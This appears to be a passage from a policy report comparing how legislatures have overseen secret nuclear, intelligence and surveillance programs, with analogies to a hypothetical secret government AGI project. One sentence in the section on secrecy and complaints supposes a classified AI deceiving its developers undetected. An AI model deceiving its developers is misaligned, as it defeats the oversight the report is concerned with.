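Winston Churchill was as secretive about the bomb as Roosevelt. In March 1944 he refused to let even the ministers for the army, navy and air force know about it. By early 1945 the King's private secretary knew far more about the bomb than anyone in the War Cabinet except Churchill and the minister in charge, according to *The Nuclear Certificate*, a chapter of Peter Hennessy's *Cabinets and the Bomb* (2007).

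Clement Attlee, who became prime minister in July 1945, set up a committee of ministers on atomic energy, and that December it approved a reactor to make plutonium. In October 1946 Hugh Dalton, who ran the Treasury, and Stafford Cripps, who ran the Board of Trade, opposed building a plant to enrich uranium, arguing that a struggling economy could not afford the £30–40 million. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, wanted a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", and he prevailed.

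On January 8, 1947, Attlee brought the decision to develop the weapon itself before a new committee, which never met again. *Chronology*, in the same volume, lists Attlee and five other ministers as participants, but not Dalton or Cripps. The absence of spending ministers was "no coincidence", according to History of Government's *What's the Context* (2022), a post by the government's own historians. Attlee had less to fear from the opposition. In November 1945 Churchill had told Parliament he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody challenged him.

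On May 12, 1948, sixteen months after deciding to build an atomic bomb, the British government confirmed to Parliament that it was developing atomic weapons. George Jeger, a Labour member, asked whether Britain was making progress with modern weapons. The defense minister, A. V. Alexander, replied that all types were under development, "including atomic weapons". When Jeger asked for more, Alexander said that would not be in the public interest. The exchange takes up a few lines of Hansard (1948), the official record of Parliament's debates.

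Members of Parliament now knew that a bomb was coming but not what it would cost. When another Labour member, Emrys Hughes, asked about the money in July 1949, Alexander sent him a copy of the answer to Jeger (Hansard, 1949).

The money came from the Ministry of Supply's budget, according to Hansard (1952). When Churchill returned to office in late 1951, he was amazed to learn that Attlee's government had hidden about £100 million from Parliament, and he attacked Labour for it. But when Hughes asked in October 1952 how Parliament would get more control, Churchill answered that he was content to follow the previous government's precedent, and a Conservative member added that the current year's budget listed exactly £100 million, which anyone could have looked up (Hansard, 1952). That is a fair point about 1952, when Churchill had already announced Britain's first test, but it does not excuse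 hiding the earlier spending. In 1956 another Conservative minister refused to give the figures for 1951 to 1955 (Hansard, 1956).

Churchill disclosed the hydrogen bomb program much sooner. Some ministers complained in July 1954 that he had not consulted them, and the full Cabinet then discussed the weapon's morality and cost before approving it. The government announced the decision in February 1955, more than two years before Britain tested a thermonuclear device. Parliament could therefore debate the weapon while it was still a plan, but the program went ahead.

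### Chevaline

From 1968 British submarines carried American Polaris missiles, and officials worried that Soviet defenses around Moscow would shoot down the warheads. That year Lord Rothschild, dissenting from an official inquiry, warned that improving Polaris would bring "open-ended expenditure". In October 1973 Prime Minister Edward Heath and three other ministers approved the development of Chevaline, a new front end for the missile that released decoys and could maneuver in space.

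Labour took office in 1974 and kept the project going. That November Harold Wilson told the Cabinet that the planned improvements were "relatively cheap". According to Hansard (1982), the estimate was £240 million when Labour made the main funding decision that year. By 1977 it was £810 million. Part of the rise was inflation, but the 1977 figure was £494 million at 1972 prices, so the estimate had more than doubled in real terms. Wilson's successor, James Callaghan, and a small group of ministers decided to carry on.

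Francis Pym, the defense secretary in the next Conservative government, revealed Chevaline's name and its cost of about £1 billion on January 24, 1980, while opening what he said was the first Commons debate on nuclear weapons in 15 years (Hansard, 1980). Development was almost complete, so members could no longer save much by cancelling it. In May, a minister told the House of Lords which part of the defense budget had paid for Chevaline but refused to give yearly figures because they might reveal the project's timing and scope (Hansard, 1980).

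Michael Quinlan, once the defense ministry's top civil servant, gives several motives for the secrecy in his *Introduction* to Hennessy's volume. Officials did not want the Soviet Union to learn of the project too early. They also feared having to admit that it had failed, which would have made Britain's deterrent less credible. And Labour's leaders wanted to keep it from senior colleagues who opposed nuclear weapons.

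The wish to avoid an argument in Cabinet has nothing to do with the Soviet Union, but the fear of public failure is a respectable argument for secrecy, because deterrence depends on what an enemy believes. An AGI project's managers could make the same argument, since a rival might take more risks if it learned that the project was in trouble. But this argument would justify the most secrecy when the project was doing worst, which is when a legislature most needs to know.

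Disclosure did not stop Chevaline, but it changed how later governments dealt with Parliament. The 1980 debate ended in a 308 to 52 vote on a motion to adjourn, and a member later objected when ministers cited the vote as support for their nuclear policy (Hansard, 1980). In March 1981 the government put forward a motion asking the Commons to endorse Trident, the successor to Polaris, by name (Hansard, 1981).

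The defense ministry also gave cost estimates for Chevaline to the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the Commons. By the mid-1980s it was sending the committee a yearly statement on major projects. Ministers could leave out a project on security grounds, but the national auditor would see the papers and decide when to tell the committee's chairman (Hansard, *Major projects expenditure*). In February 1987 the defense secretary pointed out that the ministry had warned the committee it might sometimes withhold information even from its members (Hansard, 1987). A journalist had just revealed Zircon, a planned spy satellite whose cost the government had also hidden from Parliament.

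The committee still finds its access inadequate. In April 2024 it proposed a new select committee for highly confidential spending, including nuclear spending (Wired-Gov's *New select committee proposed to provide scrutiny of highly confidential spending*, 2024). In its report on the 2024–25 accounts, it complained again that Parliament could not see enough of the nuclear budget, which had reached £10.9 billion a year (UK Defence Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending*).

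### France

French officials had done most of the work on a bomb before any government openly decided to build one. The Atomic Energy Commission, founded in 1945, had more financial freedom than an ordinary ministry. In 1952 the National Assembly approved and funded the commission's five-year plan for reactors that would produce plutonium, the hardest ingredient of a bomb to obtain, without deciding whether France should have a bomb. The plan was officially for energy, but deputies rejected a Communist amendment that would have ruled out military use.

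The program then continued through changes of government. Pierre Mendès France discussed nuclear weapons with ministers and officials on December 26, 1954, and those present later disagreed about whether he had approved them. By the time his government fell six weeks later, the commission had a new weapons office, which a general soon took over. The next prime minister, Edgar Faure, said publicly that France would not make atomic bombs, but in May 1955 his ministers signed a secret agreement to move defense money to the commission.

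Guy Mollet took office in 1956 skeptical of building a bomb and changed his mind after the Suez crisis, when American pressure forced France and Britain to withdraw from Egypt. In April 1958 Félix Gaillard ordered preparations for a test in early 1960, days before his government fell. Charles de Gaulle came to power in June, confirmed the schedule and made the bomb an open national policy. France tested the bomb on February 13, 1960.

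Deputies finally debated a nuclear force that autumn. The government used a procedure under which its funding bill would pass unless a majority voted to bring down the government. Three no-confidence motions failed, and the bill became law over the Senate's opposition without the Assembly ever holding a yes-or-no vote on the bomb.

In a 1965 history of French atomic policy, the political scientist Lawrence Scheinman credited the program to a small group of administrators, politicians and officers, more than to governments or parliament. Several prime ministers knew about the work and let it continue, but each could put off a public decision and leave his successor with a program that was harder to stop. American presidents stay in office longer than French governments did in the 1950s, but an AGI project could still outlast the president who started it and the committee chairs who heard the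 first briefing.

### Israel

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, ran the country's nuclear program through a few trusted people, chiefly Shimon Peres at the defense ministry and the chemist Ernst David Bergmann. In October 1957 France agreed to help build a reactor near the desert town of Dimona. The site also had an underground plant for extracting plutonium.

Army commanders feared that the Dimona reactor would take money from their budget. Peres raised much of the money from wealthy Jewish donors abroad, and later wrote that they gave more than $40 million, about half the reactor's cost. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, could not have cut these funds even if it had known about them, because they never passed through the ordinary budget. A legislature would likewise be unable to cut an AGI project's funding if the money came from private investors.

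American spy planes photographed the Dimona site in 1958, but analysts were not confident about what it was until 1960. Israeli officials had told American diplomats it was a textile plant. The story reached the American press in December 1960, and on December 21 Ben-Gurion told the Knesset that Israel was building a research reactor for peaceful purposes. The United States had begun investigating Dimona two years before most Israeli legislators heard of it. Harris and Harris expect much the same of a hidden AGI project.

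In 1969 Prime Minister Golda Meir and President Richard Nixon reached a private understanding. As historians reconstruct it, Israel would neither test nor declare nuclear weapons, and the United States would stop pressing it to give them up. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the Dimona nuclear plant, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. The Knesset held its first open debate on nuclear weapons in February 2000, and the debate lasted less than an hour. Israeli officials still neither confirm nor deny that the weapons exist.

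Supporters of Israel's official silence about its nuclear arsenal say it gives neighboring states less reason to build bombs and spares the United States a confrontation with an ally. Many Israelis agree, and since the press has discussed the arsenal for decades, voters have some idea of what they are tolerating. But they can't question officials about the cost, the safety of an aging reactor or who may order an attack. Avner Cohen, a leading historian of the program, takes the strategic argument seriously but regards the silence as incompatible with democratic debate.

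### Sweden

Sweden's national defense research institute, FOA, began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and in 1954 the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for Sweden to acquire them. The country belonged to no alliance, and a small arsenal might have deterred a Soviet invasion. The Conservatives were in favor, but the governing Social Democrats were split, and the party's women's federation led the opposition. In a 1957 poll, about 40% of Swedes supported a Swedish bomb and 36% opposed it.

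In 1958 Sweden's defense research institute, FOA, presented one research program on protection against nuclear weapons and another on designing them. Parliament funded only the protection program. Choosing either side could have split Prime Minister Tage Erlander's party, so he postponed the decision on whether to build a bomb and called this "freedom of action".

The work continued as "protection research", a term the government interpreted broadly. It had some reason to, because predicting what a bomb would do to a shelter requires knowing a good deal about the bomb. In 1985 the magazine *Ny Teknik* reported that researchers had continued to work on weapon design until 1972. A government inquiry concluded two years later that they had stayed within the rules. The historian Thomas Jonter, working from declassified files, found that their research had given Sweden much of the knowledge it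 needed to build a weapon. Both findings can be true if the rules were loose enough. A law that allowed a laboratory to study defenses against superintelligence, but not to build a superintelligence, would be just as hard to enforce.

By the mid-1960s Sweden's commanders no longer wanted the bomb. The country signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ended the remaining research in 1972.

### The four countries compared

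| Program | Who decided | How officials paid for it | When the legislature learned | What changed then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, atomic bomb | Attlee and five ministers, January 1947 | Ministry of Supply budget, with the cost concealed | May 1948, without the cost | Very little; later ministers also withheld figures |
| Britain, Chevaline | Small groups of ministers under both parties, from 1973 | Within a general heading of the defense budget | January 1980, near completion | Chevaline continued; Parliament voted on Trident by name and got a yearly projects statement |
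| France | Officials and successive prime ministers, 1954–58 | An energy plan and secret transfers of defense money | Reactors in 1952; an open weapons policy from 1958 | Funding became law in 1960 without a direct vote |
| Israel | Ben-Gurion and a few aides | Private donations and concealed public money | December 1960, as a peaceful reactor | The program continued; officials still say nothing about weapons |
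| Sweden | Government and parliament, after public debate | Open research funds, partly under a misleading label | From the start, though not all the details | Parliament refused to fund weapon design; no bomb |

In Britain, France and Israel, legislators got a chance to object only after officials had built much of the nuclear program. That chance did not lead any of the three countries to give up its program. Sweden's parliament became involved before the country had a weapon or an expensive factory for making one.

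### Did openness decide the outcome in Sweden?

The delay in Sweden's decision is the best evidence that openness mattered. In the mid-1950s Sweden's military commanders wanted a bomb, and Prime Minister Tage Erlander was somewhat sympathetic. He might have said yes if he could have settled the matter with five colleagues, as Attlee did in Britain. Because the debate was public, he had to wait, and by 1965 public support for a bomb had fallen to about 17%.

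But other factors also weighed against a Swedish bomb during those years. Nuclear weapons would have taken money from the aircraft the air force wanted. The United States discouraged a Swedish bomb and sold Sweden reactor fuel on the condition that it not use the fuel for weapons. Many Swedish planners came to expect American help in a war even without a treaty, and some feared that a small arsenal would attract a Soviet attack instead of preventing one. Sweden also lacked a large source of plutonium for most of this time, so even an early decision to build a bomb would not have produced one quickly.

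Public opposition was not necessary to stop a program like Sweden's. Switzerland was also neutral and wealthy, and its government was interested in a bomb. Swiss voters rejected a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons in 1962, and in 1963 they voted against requiring a referendum before the country acquired any. Switzerland still never built one, and it formally ended its program in 1988.

Cost alone doesn't settle the question either. Quinlan notes that France's nuclear burden was almost always several times Britain's, yet France agonized less visibly over it. Israel, though smaller and poorer than Sweden, also bore the cost. The French and Israeli governments thought they could not rely on an ally to save them, while Sweden, though neutral, increasingly thought it could.

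Sweden probably gave up the bomb for reasons of strategy and cost, and openness helps to explain why it had not committed itself to building one before those reasons emerged. If a secret committee had started production in 1955, there might already have been factories and careers to defend when doubts arose in the 1960s. In Britain, Callaghan's ministers continued with Chevaline despite their doubts about its cost.

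### What four chosen cases can tell us

These four cases show that elected governments can hide very expensive weapons programs from their legislatures in peacetime, and that rival parties will sometimes keep the same secret. They are no guide to how often this happens. The cases are also not independent, because France helped Israel, British scientists had worked on the American bomb, and the United States influenced all four countries.

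Britain and France revealed their programs with test explosions. Chevaline came to light after a change of government, Dimona through foreign spy planes, and Sweden's design work through reporters. If a secret program failed early and at little cost, few people would have had reason to mention it, and its files might still be closed. If such failures are missing from the record, secret programs look more successful than they were. Programs that succeeded and stayed secret are missing too, which makes governments look worse at keeping secrets than they are. Nobody knows which gap is larger. The record could be even less complete for AI, because a government can test a new model inside a closed building, without an explosion for other countries to detect.

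## How well legislative oversight of secret programs has worked since 1946

After World War II, Congress gave one committee far more access to a secret weapons program than British, French or Israeli legislators ever got. Congress has since tried several weaker arrangements, mostly for intelligence agencies. The record of these arrangements is the best evidence of how legislators behave when officials give them access to secret programs.

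### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946, had nine senators and nine representatives. It oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb program from the Army. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, the Joint Committee was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could write legislation, and it handled every bill on atomic energy. The law required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress later reused for the intelligence agencies. Most committees could hire four professional staff and six clerks, but the Joint Committee averaged about 20 staff and could hire any experts it wanted.

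The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also heard about plans early enough to change them. From 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission had to put certain decisions, such as sharing atomic data with another country, before the committee for 30 days. Other legislators knew much less. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the United States had or where it kept them. He found out only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

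But the members were enthusiasts who pressed a cautious commission to expand its programs, and one observer credited them with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, who studied the committee in 1961, thought that without it the country would almost certainly have spent substantially less on atomic energy. They also found that the committee settled many policy questions privately with the executive and then gave Congress a single bill to accept. By 1974, according to a White House file in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, many members of Congress felt inadequately informed about nuclear matters. Two years later, the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

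The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy sometimes used its access for the public's benefit, as in 1957, when it held open hearings on the dangers of radioactive fallout. Congress abolished it in 1977, after concern about reactor safety and the spread of nuclear weapons had weakened support for its mission. Its history suggests that access alone is not enough for effective oversight. The committee had the staff, the documents and much of the power over funding, but for most of its existence few of its members doubted that the nuclear program should grow.

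### The Church Committee and the vote on Angola

Oversight of the CIA was much weaker. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, many people thought the small subcommittees nominally responsible for it were too close to the agency. In December 1974 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. The Senate then set up an investigation under Frank Church, with about 150 staff and the power to demand documents.

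The Church Committee found that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters in the United States between 1953 and 1973. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had obtained millions of private telegrams. The committee also documented at least eight CIA plots to kill Fidel Castro. Almost nobody in Congress had known about any of this. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977.

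Congress also stopped a secret program during these years. In July 1975 President Ford approved covert aid to two factions in Angola's civil war. As a new law required, the CIA told senior members of several committees about the program. Senator Dick Clark, who chaired a subcommittee on Africa, traveled to the region that August and came back doubting the official account. By December the CIA had committed about $32 million and used up its reserve, so Ford needed Congress to approve another $28 million. After the press reported the operation, the Senate voted 54 to 22 to cut off the money, and the House agreed in January.

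Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, blamed the vote for letting a Soviet-backed faction win, so not everyone counts it as a success. But Congress did control the program, because Clark had information from outside the CIA and the president could not continue without asking for more money.

### Iran-Contra

President Reagan's staff found a way around that power. In October 1984 Congress barred the intelligence agencies from spending money to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. National Security Council staff led by Oliver North, a Marine officer, then raised $34 million for the Contras from foreign governments and $2.7 million from private donors. Congress could not cut off this money because it had not provided it, just as Israel's parliament could not cut off the private donations for Dimona.

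The administration was also secretly selling missiles to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon, and North sent at least $3.8 million of the profits to the Contras. In January 1986 Reagan signed a finding that approved the sales and directed the CIA not to tell Congress, and not even the Gang of Eight knew. Legislators learned of the sales that November from press reports, the first of them in a Lebanese magazine.

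In August 1986, after press reports about Oliver North's involvement with the Contras, members of the House Intelligence Committee questioned him at the White House. He falsely denied raising money for the Contras or giving them military advice, and the committee dropped the matter. The members had asked about the right activities, but this did little good because they relied on his word and did not obtain his files.

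Congress responded to the Iran-Contra affair in 1989 by giving the CIA an inspector general who needs Senate confirmation and reports to the intelligence committees. Courts overturned Oliver North's convictions because his testimony to Congress, given under immunity, might have influenced the witnesses at his trial.

### The reconnaissance office's building and its savings

The National Reconnaissance Office, which buys and runs American spy satellites, was founded in 1961, but the government did not admit that it existed until 1992. Congress funded it every year, so the intelligence committees should have been able to track its money.

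In August 1994 the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee announced that the National Reconnaissance Office was building a headquarters near Washington for about $310 million, and said they had not known the full cost. The office had passed the site off as belonging to the contractor Rockwell. A review by the Pentagon and the CIA found no deliberate deception, but it criticized the office for spreading the cost across its budget instead of listing the building as a single project.

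A year later the press reported that the office had also built up more than $1 billion in unspent money. Later estimates reached about $4 billion. Managers of separate programs within the office had each kept their own reserves because satellite costs are hard to predict. In February 1996 the director of central intelligence, John Deutch, removed the office's two top officials.

Legislators had approved all of this money and had the right to see the accounts. They failed because they paid too little attention and lacked accounting skill. An AGI project that ordered chips years ahead could build up similar reserves, perhaps without anyone intending to deceive Congress.

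### Warrantless surveillance

On October 4, 2001, President Bush authorized the NSA to collect some international communications of people in the United States without a warrant, along with bulk records of calls and emails. Over the next four years, the NSA held 17 briefings for members of Congress, mostly for the leaders of the intelligence committees. Those briefed could not bring experts or discuss what they heard with colleagues.

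John D. Rockefeller IV, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance program on July 17, 2003. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that day, by hand because he could not give the letter to a typist. He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that, without staff or a lawyer to consult, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the program. He put a copy of the letter in a safe, and the program continued.

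The most effective challenge came from inside the executive branch. Until 2003 only one lawyer in the Justice Department office that judged the program's legality had access to it, and he approved it. When other lawyers there gained access, they concluded that part of it was unlawful. In March 2004 several senior officials prepared to resign, and Bush changed that part. This strongly supports Pozen's view that a secret's depth depends on what kinds of people know it.

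*The New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005, after holding the story for more than a year. Congress then legalized a revised form of the surveillance, most lastingly in 2008 through Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, which gives legislators leverage they never had over the original program. In June 2026, days before a deadline, seven Republican senators joined nearly all Democrats to block a long-term renewal. They objected to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting director of national intelligence (Cappelletti, Jalonick and Tucker, 2026, *Republican senators warn surveillance program may lapse after Trump intel pick backlash*). The committee's Republican chairman warned of a serious gap in foreign intelligence. An expiry date is therefore a powerful but blunt check, because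 senators had to threaten a program many of them valued in order to influence who would run it.

### The CIA's detention program and the Senate's study of it

The CIA began using what it called enhanced interrogation techniques in August 2002 and briefed the leaders of the intelligence committees the next month. Most of the committees' members learned of the techniques on September 6, 2006, the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the program. In the meantime CIA officials had destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations, although Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, had warned the agency in writing not to.

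News of the destroyed tapes led the Senate committee to investigate. In March 2009, two months after President Obama ended the program, the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full study. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records. The study, about 6,700 pages long, identified 119 prisoners and found that at least 26 of them did not meet the CIA's own standard for detention. It concluded that the agency had repeatedly misled Congress, the White House and the public about how well the techniques worked.

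The CIA admitted serious mistakes but denied a systematic effort to mislead, and said the interrogations had produced useful intelligence. Critics also pointed out that the staff had not interviewed the officials involved. Republicans on the committee withdrew early, partly because a criminal inquiry made witnesses reluctant to talk.

The committee's staff had to read the documents on computers that the CIA provided. In early 2010 CIA personnel removed about 900 documents that the staff had been able to read. In January 2014 the agency searched the staff's part of the network because it suspected that the staff had obtained an internal CIA review that supported some of their findings. The agency's director, John Brennan, dismissed accusations of hacking. That July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files. Brennan apologized to the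 committee's leaders, but a panel he appointed recommended no punishment.

In December 2014 the Senate published a summary, about 500 pages long, of its report on the CIA's detention and interrogation program. It is the most thorough account a legislature has produced of a secret American program, and it shows what trained staff can find in original records. But it came more than five years after the program had ended, too late to be oversight. It did provide accountability, though nobody at the CIA went to prison for what it described.

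### Why secrecy silences complaints

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways for a legislature to watch an agency. In "police patrols", members and their staff regularly inspect some of the agency's work for problems. With "fire alarms", Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to learn what an agency is doing and to complain about it, then responds to their complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members sensibly prefer alarms because they take less of members' time and point them to problems voters care about.

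Oversight that relies on outsiders to raise alarms works badly for secret programs. A farmer notices when a subsidy fails to arrive, but few Americans whose letters the CIA opened could have known about it. Secrecy also deprives Congress of help from the think tanks and interest groups that fill gaps in its knowledge on other subjects, as an article on the political science site Good Authority points out. If a classified AI deceived its developers, it might not harm any outsider until it was too late for a complaint to help.

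The remaining source of warnings is people inside the program, who take a risk by speaking up. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, helped the Pentagon's inspector general investigate a wasteful data analysis program and shared his concerns with congressional staff. He later talked to a reporter, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with crimes carrying up to 35 years in prison. Their case collapsed, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor.

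Official channels for whistleblowers have sometimes worked. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that Trump had asked Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The acting director of national intelligence withheld the complaint from Congress, but the inspector general told the intelligence committees that it existed, and they received it within weeks. Trump fired the inspector general in April 2020.

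Unauthorized leaks have changed more laws. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong but could not lawfully explain why outside Congress. That June, Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended the practice two years later. Officials say the leaks also exposed legitimate operations abroad, which an orderly disclosure could have protected.

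### What the committees have time to inspect

If complaints can't reach Congress, its committees have to look for problems themselves. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, written about ten years after the September 11 attacks, Zegart measured how much they did this. She interviewed more than 80 officials, legislators and staff, and compared the intelligence committees with other congressional committees.

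| Measure | Intelligence | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| House committee hearings in 2005 | 23 | 77 in Energy and Commerce; 104 in Foreign Affairs |
| Bills considered per year in the Senate, 1985–2005 | 6 | 118 in Foreign Relations; 161 in Banking |
| House members with ten or more years on the committee | 5% | 32% in Armed Services |
| Change in Senate committee staff, 1977–2007 | Down 15% | Up 59% in Armed Services |

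Zegart blames weak oversight on incentives. Voters rarely care about intelligence, and members of Congress can't talk about their work on it or use it to bring roads and bridges to their districts. Only 2 of the 535 members of one recent Congress had ever worked for an intelligence agency. House rules also limited members to a few terms on the intelligence committee. One staff member estimated that fewer than half of the committee's members came in to read the classified material.

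She acknowledges that these numbers miss some oversight. Phone calls between staff and agencies are hard to count, and officials sometimes drop a plan because they expect trouble from a committee. More hearings would also not necessarily mean better questions. Her interviews strengthen the case that oversight is weak, since nearly everyone she spoke to, including the overseers, thought it was bad and getting worse.

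Zegart's most useful finding for an AGI project is that agencies that lost an argument with the intelligence committees could quietly appeal to the appropriations committees. The intelligence committees recommend budgets, but the appropriations committees provide the funds. The appropriators were also overworked, with each staff member of the Senate's defense subcommittee responsible for about $91 billion. In 2004 Senator Rockefeller revealed on the Senate floor that the intelligence committee had twice voted to cancel a secret program. The appropriators had funded it both times. The press identified it as a satellite project whose cost had grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion.

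Knowledge of a secret program can also be split among so many congressional committees that no member understands the whole. In October 2017 militants killed four American soldiers in Niger, and senior senators said they had known little about the mission. *Congressional Oversight of Modern Warfare* (Hathaway, Kuehne et al., 2021) found that this was mainly because officials had told different committees about different parts of the work in Niger, and no member could put them together. Executive concealment was not the main cause.

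Gibson (2017), in *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight*, argues that having too many overseers lets each one neglect the job and lets agencies choose the friendliest one. Both problems appear in the record. But giving one committee all the oversight, as Congress did for atomic energy, makes it easier for the agency to win over its only overseer. Hathaway and her colleagues also reject a single national security committee, and they want committees to share more of what they know.

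### Members who preferred not to know

Defenders of the executive often answer that Congress was unwilling to seek information, more than it was deceived. In 1956 Senator Leverett Saltonstall, who helped oversee the CIA, said the problem was "our reluctance, if you will, to seek information" rather than officials' reluctance to talk. The Senate then rejected a proposal for a joint committee on the CIA by 59 votes to 27.

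Porter Goss, who led the House Intelligence Committee before he ran the CIA, said in 2009 that the congressional leaders briefed on the CIA's interrogation techniques in 2002 had understood and supported them. Nancy Pelosi, who attended a briefing with him, replied that the CIA had not told them it was already using waterboarding. After Rockefeller released his letter on surveillance, the Republican chairman of his committee said he had never heard Rockefeller object at the briefings. Hathaway (2021) writes in *National Security Lawyering in the Post-War Era* that Congress and the courts have mostly opted out of constraining the government's national security lawyers.

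Members of Congress had more power than they used. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in Congress, so Senator Mike Gravel could read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting in 1971. No member used this protection to reveal the surveillance or interrogation programs. Anyone who did would have risked being punished by their chamber and losing future access, and might have exposed a program that was saving lives.

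This defense is largely right about the members who knew. It does not apply to the hundreds of members who were never told, or to their voters. It also makes secret briefings look worse as a form of control, because a legislator who stays silent in one escapes blame both for approving a program and for failing to stop it.

### What went with effective oversight

| Program | Who in Congress knew | What they had to work with | Result |
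|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946–77 | 18 members | Expert staff, full access and growing power over money | Strong influence, mostly toward expansion |
| Angola, 1975 | Senior members of several committees | Clark's own inquiries, press reports and a request for new money | Congress ended the aid |
| Iran-Contra, 1984–86 | Nobody knew of the arms sales | No files, and no control over outside money | Continued until the press exposed it |
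| Reconnaissance office, 1994–96 | Committees approved the funds | Access to accounts that scattered the costs | Officials removed after the money had built up |
| Surveillance, 2001–05 | A few leaders | Briefings without staff or outside advice | Continued; Congress later legalized much of it |
| CIA detention, 2002–09 | Committee leaders; the full committees from 2006 | Briefings at first; staff and millions of pages from 2009 | A thorough account after the program ended |

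In these cases, control of funding was the most effective way to stop a program, and staff with access to original documents were best at finding out what had happened. Outside disclosure came before most of the important votes. None of these was enough alone. The reconnaissance office depended on Congress for money, yet its overseers still lost track of billions of dollars. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of each condition, especially since the Angola vote came just after defeat in Vietnam, when Congress was unusually willing to confront a president.

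The record is also biased toward failure, because quiet corrections don't prompt investigations the way scandals do. In 1983, the press reported that the CIA had dropped a plan to overthrow the government of Suriname after the intelligence committees objected. That success would be missing from the record if nobody had leaked the story. The think tank CNAS (2019) notes that even other members of Congress may not understand how effective the committees are. Failures that nobody exposed are missing too, and they can stay hidden for a long time, as the CIA's twenty years of opening letters show.

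### Disputes over notification since 2025

The arrangements for briefing only a few leaders rely on officials to tell both parties. Republican leaders had advance notice when the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees said they had none. Patell and Guest note that the administration said it did not need Congress's approval for the bombing, which some members disputed. That October, the administration briefed Republican senators on its strikes against suspected drug boats without inviting Democrats.

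Congressional leaders learned of the January 2026 US operation to capture Nicolás Maduro only after it had begun. Trump said Congress tended to leak. The need for surprise is a legitimate reason to delay notice of a raid that lasts a few hours, but it would be a poor reason to withhold notice of an AGI project that lasts for years.

In late October the senior minority-party members of two House committees questioned Trump's use of AI to inform military operations. According to *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026), they asked for a closed briefing on matters including vendor contracts, cybersecurity safeguards and rules for keeping AI-related documents. Minority members can ask for a briefing but generally can't issue subpoenas without the majority.

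The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, can still inspect much of the Pentagon's AI work. It found that the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The auditors have had far less access to the CIA, which resisted their audits for decades.

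Even for acknowledged programs, outsiders now have less information. In November the Pentagon's main AI office, newly renamed the Super Intelligence Office, listed only two leaders on its website. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI software for command and intelligence. Congress can demand the name, but a contractor or soldier who notices a problem may not know whom to tell.

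## Whether secrecy makes a program faster or slower

Officials who keep a program from most of Congress often say that telling more people would slow it down or expose it. A president starting an AGI project would probably make the same argument, citing a race with China. But fast secret programs have usually had advantages besides secrecy: plenty of money, first claim on scarce workers and materials, and freedom from many of the usual rules on bidding, paperwork and review.

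None of these requires secrecy. Congress can appropriate money openly, the Defense Production Act lets a president put some orders ahead of others, and other transaction agreements already free the Pentagon from much of its contracting procedure. Secrecy does, however, deny potential opponents the chance to object. When President Eisenhower approved the U-2 spy plane in November 1954, he wanted to keep it clear of the Defense Department's bureaucracy and of rivalries among the armed services. Some Air Force officials had opposed it to protect aircraft of their own. Avoiding a fight like that can save months, but secrecy also slows a program when researchers can't build on each other's work or engineers have to wait for clearances.

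### What secrecy orders did to later inventions

Some of the best measurements of secrecy's effects come from patents. During World War II, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their applications secret, and those who disobeyed faced up to two years in prison. It issued more than 11,000 of these orders, covering about one in every 25 patent applications, for inventions such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber.

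The economist Daniel Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, identified 8,475 of these applications, excluding the Manhattan Project's. By 1979, 6,353 of them had become patents. Officials had picked out the important inventions for secrecy, so Gross could not measure its effect simply by comparing secret patents with public ones. He therefore used differences in how long inventions had stayed secret. The government lifted nearly all the orders on November 30, 1945, so an invention from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years and one from early 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared both with public patents from the same field and year. As a check, he also looked at 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy and let through.

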